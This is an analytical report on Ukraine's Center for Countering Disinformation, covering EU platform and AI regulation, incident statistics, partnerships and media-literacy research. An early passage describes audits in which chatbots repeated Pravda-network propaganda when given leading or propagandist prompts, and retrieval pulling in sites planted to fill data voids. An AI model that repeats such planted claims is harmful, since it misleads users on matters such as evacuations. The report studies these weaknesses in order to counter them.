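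In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. Its staff asked about each claim neutrally, with a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce propaganda. About 33% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim. Every chatbot repeated at least one of the claims, and seven linked to articles on Pravda sites. PISM mistakenly reports the 33% as a third of the chatbots rather than a third of the answers.

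*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. About 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often while warning that the claims were unverified or false. The references appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, were the main problem, and found little evidence that Russia had successfully manipulated the models.

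The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network had pushed, and two of its three styles of question invited a false answer. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it cannot show how often an ordinary user gets Russian propaganda. The academic study cannot either, since it was small and also concentrated on disinformation. Both tested models that companies have since replaced, so neither rate describes the chatbots people use now.

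The two explanations also overlap. Suppose someone asks about a secret NATO base in a small Ukrainian town, and only Pravda sites have written about one. The chatbot finds those sites because nobody else has covered the subject, but if the network's operators published the story to fill that gap, they have still manipulated the answer. The study does provide evidence against the idea that volume alone can drown out good sources on a well-covered subject. The claim about American biological weapons is well covered, because fact-checkers have rebutted it for years. Kovalenko's best-known examples may therefore be among the claims that chatbots are least likely to repeat.

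The press reports of Kovalenko's overview include no recommendations for AI companies. PISM proposed that EU law require outside audits of training data. Audits would help if chatbots pick up false claims mostly through training. But the links to Pravda articles suggest they pick them up mostly through retrieval, in which case it would help more to change which sites a chatbot treats as reliable and to have it tell users when it cannot find a reliable source.

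A chatbot that repeats disinformation would not necessarily change public opinion, because people with settled views on the war may dismiss answers that contradict them.

False answers to factual questions are a more immediate danger. Someone who asks whether a town has fallen may have no prior opinion and may simply believe the answer. One false answer about an evacuation route could do serious harm without changing anybody's politics.

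### What EU rules would change

Kovalenko relies on cooperation, but an alternative is to give platforms legal duties. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching the law's transparency rules (Vlahčević Lisinski, *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, 2026). The EU's voluntary code on disinformation also became a formal code of conduct under the law on 1 July 2025 (EDMO, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2025).

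The law does not ban disinformation as such. The main remedy for a deepfake that is deceptive but otherwise legal is a prominent mark rather than removal, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*. The strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large platforms. Telegram is not designated, has not signed the disinformation code and has no system for reporting disinformation, Vlahčević Lisinski notes. The EU model is therefore weakest on Telegram, the platform Ukrainian officials disagree about most.

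The EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI systems to ensure that others can detect AI-generated output, and it requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. A first draft of the accompanying code of practice suggested a common icon, shown by the time a viewer first sees the deepfake, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes*.

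Russian propagandists will not label their own videos. Labels can still help if platforms detect and mark the videos, but their design matters. The Dais' *Human or AI?* reports that small labels had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted or shared AI-generated content in a Canadian experiment with a mock Facebook feed. A tiny icon under an AI-generated video of a weeping soldier might therefore satisfy a regulator but have almost no effect on viewers.

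Neither law binds platforms in Ukraine until the country joins the EU, and Ukrainian law does not make large platforms liable for spreading disinformation. *Countering AI-powered disinformation through national regulation* (Marushchak, Petrov and Khoperiya, 2025) aims to close that gap. Khoperiya (also spelled Khoperia), now the Center's acting head, was Kovalenko's deputy when she co-wrote the paper. It argues that advertising revenue gives platforms a reason to tolerate disinformation, and that enforceable rules are the only consistent solution. It favors co-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and a legislature or regulator approves them and checks how well they work.

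The paper goes well beyond anything Kovalenko is known to have said. It describes the Center making proposals to the National Security and Defense Council and platforms carrying out the Council's decisions, whereas TikTok could refuse under the procedure Kovalenko described. He may not have shared his deputy's views, but they may be a better guide than his own statements to where the Center will go next.

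Parliament has moved slowly. In March 2024, twelve members introduced draft law 11115 to regulate Telegram, according to Centre UA's *Regulations on Telegram* (2024). A bill on information-sharing platforms was still a draft in May 2025, when the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organization, issued its *Legal Opinion on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2025).

### Free speech and the alternative of better news

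Cooperation without legal duties can be worse for free speech than regulation. A speaker can appeal a court's removal order, but if TikTok deletes a post under its own rules after a request from the Center, the speaker may never learn that the state was involved. In favor of Kovalenko's procedure, the Center has to name a law or a verdict, and a private company can refuse. However, a company that wants good relations with a government at war may rarely refuse.

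Marushchak and colleagues acknowledge the danger, citing the United Nations standard that a state restricting speech must show the precise threat and why its action is necessary and proportionate. They also draw two principles from the EU's disinformation code: governments should have no power to compel moderation, and platforms should not remove messages only because someone thinks they are false. The first principle is hard to reconcile with their proposal that platforms carry out the Council's decisions.

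Removal systems also make mistakes that Russia can exploit. In November 2022 the news agency RBC-Ukraine posted a video on Facebook of children greeting fighters from the Azov unit in newly liberated Kherson. Facebook restricted the reach of the agency's page after complaints from users who were probably Russian (International Media Support, 2025). The agency appealed and asked its readers to do the same. Two months later a Ukrainian minister announced that Meta would no longer block content about Azov. A smaller newsroom without a minister's help might have waited much longer.

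Publishing the requests would be a modest safeguard. The Digital Services Act requires "trusted flaggers", organizations whose notices platforms must handle first, to report on those notices every year. NASK, a Polish state research institute, has published a report on how platforms answered its notices, *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (2026). A Ukrainian equivalent could list how many requests the Center made, how many each platform refused and how many removals users successfully appealed, which would also show whether TikTok deserved Kovalenko's praise.

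Others put more weight on independent media than on removing posts. If chatbots repeat Russian claims where reliable reporting is missing, a local newspaper there does more good than a new law. For prevention, Marushchak and colleagues similarly want civil society, journalists and academics to lead in building a reliable news network, with a smaller role for the state because the constitution guarantees free speech. This approach avoids making the government a judge of truth, which was critics' objection to the Center's 2022 list. But it is slow, and a newspaper cannot remove a fake video that reaches two million people overnight.

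Kovalenko's defense of pro-Ukrainian Telegram channels resembles this argument, since he too thought that good sources could displace bad ones. But a channel that has an anonymous owner and works closely with the state lacks the independence of an independent newspaper, even if it is patriotic and often right. The status of such channels is still in dispute. On 2 December 2026, three of the largest, Trukha, INSIDER UA and Times of Ukraine, complained of an attack on free speech by rival media, a member of parliament and the state's economic crime agency, according to Сергієнко (2026), in *Найбільші Telegram-медіа України заявили про наступ на свободу слова*.

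Public support for stricter rules may be falling. In a July 2026 poll by the research company Active Group, 56.1% of Ukrainians backed European standards for removing content, down from 67.2% in May, UNN reported. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than four points, so the eleven-point fall would probably reflect a change in opinion or in how the pollsters asked the question. Most respondents still backed European standards, but that does not mean they would support removal requests from a security council body, since the EU rules include rights to an explanation and an appeal that Ukrainian users do not yet have.

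## Work with allies and media literacy

When Kovalenko left the Center, he said it had greatly strengthened its cooperation with international partners, but he named none of them in the statement as 24 Канал reported it. The best evidence for his claim is a report that the Center published in June 2026 with the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service.

### A joint report with the EU

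*Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), by the EEAS and the Center for Countering Disinformation, covers Russian efforts between January 2025 and May 2026 to turn people against Ukraine joining the EU. The Center analyzed campaigns aimed at Ukrainians, and the EEAS analyzed those aimed at people in the EU. Together they sorted Russian outlets into four layers: official channels, state media, outlets that hide their links to the state, and outlets that follow the same line without a proven link.

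A typical story passes through several layers. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service accuses Ukrainian leaders of corruption in a press release that cites anonymous sources. The state news agencies TASS and Sputnik report the accusation, and less obviously Russian sites translate it into EU languages. A German reader may then read the story with no sign that it came from a spy agency.

The Center's most useful contribution is a map of a network called ZOV, whose 68 websites, 40 Telegram channels and 40 VKontakte pages pose as local news services for Ukrainian regions and cities. ZOV is the part of the Pravda network that targets Ukraine, so the map could also help AI companies decide which sites to keep out of chatbots' searches.

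The Center's headline figures are harder to use. Its staff found 244,000 publications about accession, with 1.39 billion views, or about 5,700 views each. Only about 2,660 of the sources showed signs of inauthentic behavior, such as coordinated posting. The total may therefore include ordinary news and honest criticism of the EU, so 1.39 billion shouldn't be treated as the audience for Russian propaganda. The EEAS investigated about 80 incidents, a count that can't be combined with the Center's count of publications. This difference helps explain why the two bodies called for more standardized exchanges of information.

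The EEAS also described a campaign that used partial deepfakes. Its makers took celebrity videos from Cameo, a service that sells personal video messages, and laid fake audio over them so that the celebrities seemed to oppose aid to Ukraine.

The report recommends sanctions and closer work with law enforcement. The EEAS's announcement, *New joint report exposes desperate Russian attempts to derail Ukraine’s journey*, lists such measures as options but doesn't attribute any specific sanction or removal to the report. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, and Budanov wrote the forewords, so these don't show what part Kovalenko played in the work.

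### Visits, exercises and other bodies' agreements

The Center's staff also went on study visits organized by EUAM Ukraine, an EU mission that advises on civilian security reform. They went to Rome in March 2025 (EUAM Ukraine's *Joint Efforts Against FIMI* (2025)) and to Spain that November (EUAM Ukraine's *High-Level CCD Delegation Conducts Strategic Study Visit to Spain* (2025)). After a four-day visit to Portugal in May 2026, deputy head Karolina Tymkiv said it had helped establish closer professional contacts, according to EUAM Ukraine's *Strategic Communication Cooperation Building Resilience Across the European Information Space* (2026).

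Contacts can matter a great deal when a fake crosses a border overnight, but they are hard to count as an achievement. More concretely, an EUAM official said the European Democracy Shield, an EU initiative against foreign manipulation, offered Ukrainian institutions access to early warning systems and pooled analysis. He gave no example of the Center receiving a warning this way. The visits began before Kovalenko took charge. EUAM Ukraine's *Countering Russia's Disinformation for a Safer Europe and a Safer World* (2023) describes a 2023 visit to Helsinki that included his predecessor, Shapovalov.

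There is less evidence of work with NATO. In a review of its 2025 activities, EEAS (2026) describes an event with NATO as the largest gathering yet of government analysts who study foreign manipulation. The EEAS also sent experts to Ukraine that year to work on common standards and joint actions. That work may have contributed to the shared model in the joint report, but the Center's role in either activity is unclear.

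Other Ukrainian bodies led several of the partnerships that might seem to support Kovalenko's claim. The culture ministry announced a dialogue with the United Kingdom on foreign manipulation, and the first coordination meeting took place in September 2025 (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine and UK launch strategic partnership dialogue on info security* (2025)). A month later, the EEAS met the National Security and Defense Council's cybersecurity center, a separate body from Kovalenko's (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukraine and the EU deepen partnership to counter hybrid threats* (2025)). The foreign ministry initiated a first online consultation with Hybrid CoE (ICTIP's *A new stage of cooperation between Ukraine and the Hybrid CoE* (2025)). The foreign ministry also joined with the Centre for Strategic Communication to respond around the clock to hostile campaigns abroad,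 including those focused on AI (Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA, Center for Strategic Communications to launch 24/7 response* (2025)).

The Center may have taken part in a three-day exercise in June 2026, in which Ukrainian officials practiced responding to foreign manipulation of a post-war election. The Council of Europe's *Ukrainian Authorities Strengthen Interagency Preparedness to Counter Election Related Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) lists "counter-disinformation bodies" among the participants. Such an exercise can show whether the election commission knows whom to contact about a deepfake of a candidate.

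Partnerships can also end. In June 2024 the United States and Poland launched the Ukraine Communications Group in Warsaw, according to The Record's *US and Poland to fight together against Russian disinformation*. The United States later ended its memoranda on countering disinformation with about 22 countries in Europe and Africa. James Rubin, who had led the American agency behind the memoranda, called this "unilateral disarmament", according to UNN's *US ends cooperation with Europe on countering disinformation*.

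### What the EU's 540 cases measure

The EEAS recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving about 10,500 social media channels and websites. Ukraine was a target in 112 of them, France in 107, Moldova in 94 and Germany in 71. The figures for the 15 most targeted countries add up to 599, so some incidents must count towards more than one country.

The EEAS defines an incident as an action by one or more hostile actors that is intended to deceive. Its analysts record the posts, channels and techniques involved in a standard data format. AI is one possible technique, so both a deepfake and a letter forged without AI can count as incidents. EEAS (2026) found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents (27%), up from 41 incidents the year before.

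The Center counted 191 AI operations in under four months of 2025, more than the EEAS counted worldwide in the whole year. Both counts can be right, because the EEAS investigates a selection of cases and does not cover every language, while the Center looked specifically for AI content and used its own definition of an operation. Neither count is an estimate of the total amount of AI propaganda.

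The Center used the EEAS figures as outside evidence that Ukraine was the main target and that AI had made manipulation cheaper. Kohanets's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows* reported the Center's summary of 20 March 2026. According to Ukranews' *Ukraine among main targets of information attacks using AI elements*, the Center correctly stated in a Telegram post that 147 of the 540 incidents involved AI. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU’s Information Space* (2026) wrongly describes all 540 as involving AI and gives 180 for the previous year, more than four times the EEAS's figure.

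The EEAS judged that much of the AI material was of low quality and had limited impact because few real users engaged with it. Kohanets's account omits this finding, which makes the threat seem less alarming. Ordinary viewers could easily spot many of the fake videos.

Some of the rise in AI cases could come from a change in which cases analysts investigated. The 2024 sample had 505 incidents and some 38,000 channels, according to EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's public website on disinformation. Russia is unlikely to have closed nearly three-quarters of its channels in a year while running slightly more operations, so a change in case selection is a more likely explanation for the drop. In 2025, 88% of the recorded content came from X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily. Campaigns on TikTok, where many of the fake soldiers appeared, are probably underrepresented.

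### Teaching people to recognize the tricks

The Center also tried to teach Ukrainians to recognize manipulation before they encountered it. For example, it warned about AI-made "photos" of soldiers, posted with requests to congratulate them on a birthday or wedding. In Ukrinform's *Watchdog warns Ukrainians of social media posts with AI-generated images of soldiers*, the Center explains that bots post the pictures and thousands of kind people respond, which helps the page reach more users. The page's owner can later send propaganda to this audience, which has shown that it does not look critically at pictures. The posts can also carry malicious links disguised as urgent petitions.

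The Center said only that Russia *could* use the pages this way, not that particular pages had switched from birthday posts to propaganda. Ordinary fraudsters have the same reason to build such an audience. The warning is still good advice, because avoiding the pages is safer whoever owns them.

In January 2024, the month he became head of the Center, Kovalenko also became co-host of "Pro viinu" ("About the War"), a project started by the Center and the state news agency Ukrinform. The program let him speak to the public without having to respond to a particular fake, but its effect on viewers is unknown.

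Filter, the national media literacy project, belongs to the culture ministry. In 2025 it co-published *Штучний інтелект у медіа*, a guide to AI for newsrooms, with the OSCE's support program for Ukraine, a Kyiv university's journalism institute and CEDEM. The guide covers how to check where content came from and recognize deepfakes, and includes an editorial policy template. It also has a warning for journalists about their own use of AI. The American site CNET had to correct 41 of 77 articles written with an AI tool.

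A newsroom that checks a video properly can protect thousands of readers with no training. Teaching people directly is slower. The EU Delegation in Ukraine says it held four fact-checking workshops, the last with 28 participants.

### Does the training work?

The best-known Ukrainian evidence on media literacy training predates AI-generated soldiers. Learn to Discern, a program run by the American nonprofit IREX, trained about 15,000 Ukrainians in 2015 and 2016. Murrock and colleagues (2018), in *Winning the War on State-Sponsored Propaganda*, compared participants with similar people who had not taken the course. A year and a half after the training, an unusually long follow-up, participants were 13% more likely to identify and analyze a fake news story correctly, and 25% more likely to say they checked several sources. But people who sign up for a media course may already be more careful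 than those who don't, and some participants may have said they checked sources when they didn't.

Prebunking, which warns people about a false claim or a trick before they meet it, can reach far more people at once. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube. They then asked viewers and a control group a test question, which 22,632 people answered. Within a day of watching, viewers were about five percentage points more likely than the control group to recognize the technique. In later experiments with more than 11,000 participants, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of texts and videos could last a month and that reminders helped. A single warning about soldier photos is therefore unlikely to protect anyone for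 the rest of the war.

Results from one country may not apply in another. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips helped Americans and highly educated Indians tell false headlines from mainstream ones, but had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India. The American participants also became slightly less willing to believe accurate headlines. The University College Cork researchers feared that efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes could have a similar side effect.

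None of these trials tested whether Ukrainians can resist a convincing AI video of a crying conscript. Recognizing a trick is also easier in a quiet survey than when a viewer is tired and the soldier in the video looks like a relative.

### Who should lead?

Kovalenko is not known to have said publicly whether a central state body or a loose network of civic groups and media should lead this work. Kalenský and Osadchuk (2024) make the case for the network in *How Ukraine fights Russian disinformation*, a Hybrid CoE report. They drew on 22 interviews with officials, journalists, activists and business people, including Center staff, in May and June 2023, before Kovalenko became the Center's head.

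The interviewees saw overlap as a strength. If five groups monitor Telegram, one may catch a fake that the others miss, and when several find the same fake independently, the detection is more reliable. Loose coordination also lets people act without waiting for permission. Civic groups had defended Ukraine's information space before the government became involved, and could reach some audiences better.

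Members of a network can also hold different views on when to respond, whereas a single agency with one rule would lose either caution or speed. Before the full-scale invasion, foreign ministry adviser Gosha Tykhyi and his colleagues decided to refute everything, because Russia might use any marginal story as a pretext for war. The Ukrainian company LetsData, by contrast, told clients when to leave a story alone to avoid publicizing it.

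The interviews are weaker as evidence that the system works. The interviewees largely described their own efforts, and Kalenský and Osadchuk set out to find lessons that would inspire Western countries. They did not compare Ukraine's network with a more centralized system.

The later review by Бурдяк and colleagues treats the lack of formal procedures as a failing, whereas the interviewees had thought it sped up their responses. Each judgment makes sense for a different task. Five groups are better than one at spotting a fake evacuation order. But if the army wants a video removed and the culture ministry thinks it is a genuine complaint, somebody needs the authority to decide, because more observers will not settle the disagreement.

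The network's other weakness is its funding. Kalenský and Osadchuk noted that Ukrainian civil society relied on Western support, and the United States' withdrawal from its memoranda shows how quickly a foreign government can change course. A state body has a steadier budget but is less independent of the president. European funding now supports some of the network, including the regional journalists who monitor and debunk false claims for the EU Delegation to Ukraine's *Second Quarterly Monitoring Report on Pro-Russian Disinformation Targeting EU–Ukraine Relations* (2026).

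Ukraine is still building both models. In October 2026 Detector Media announced a project to strengthen civil society's role in digital and media reforms, working with universities, newsrooms and the authorities, according to ZMINA's *New project in Ukraine to counter disinformation and support reforms* (2026). A month later, participants at a forum in Tallinn discussed Ukraine's plan for a new center on cognitive warfare, UNN reported. Kovalenko said he would stay in that field. Unless the government defines its duties carefully, the new body will add to the overlap between the Center and the Centre for Strategic Communication.
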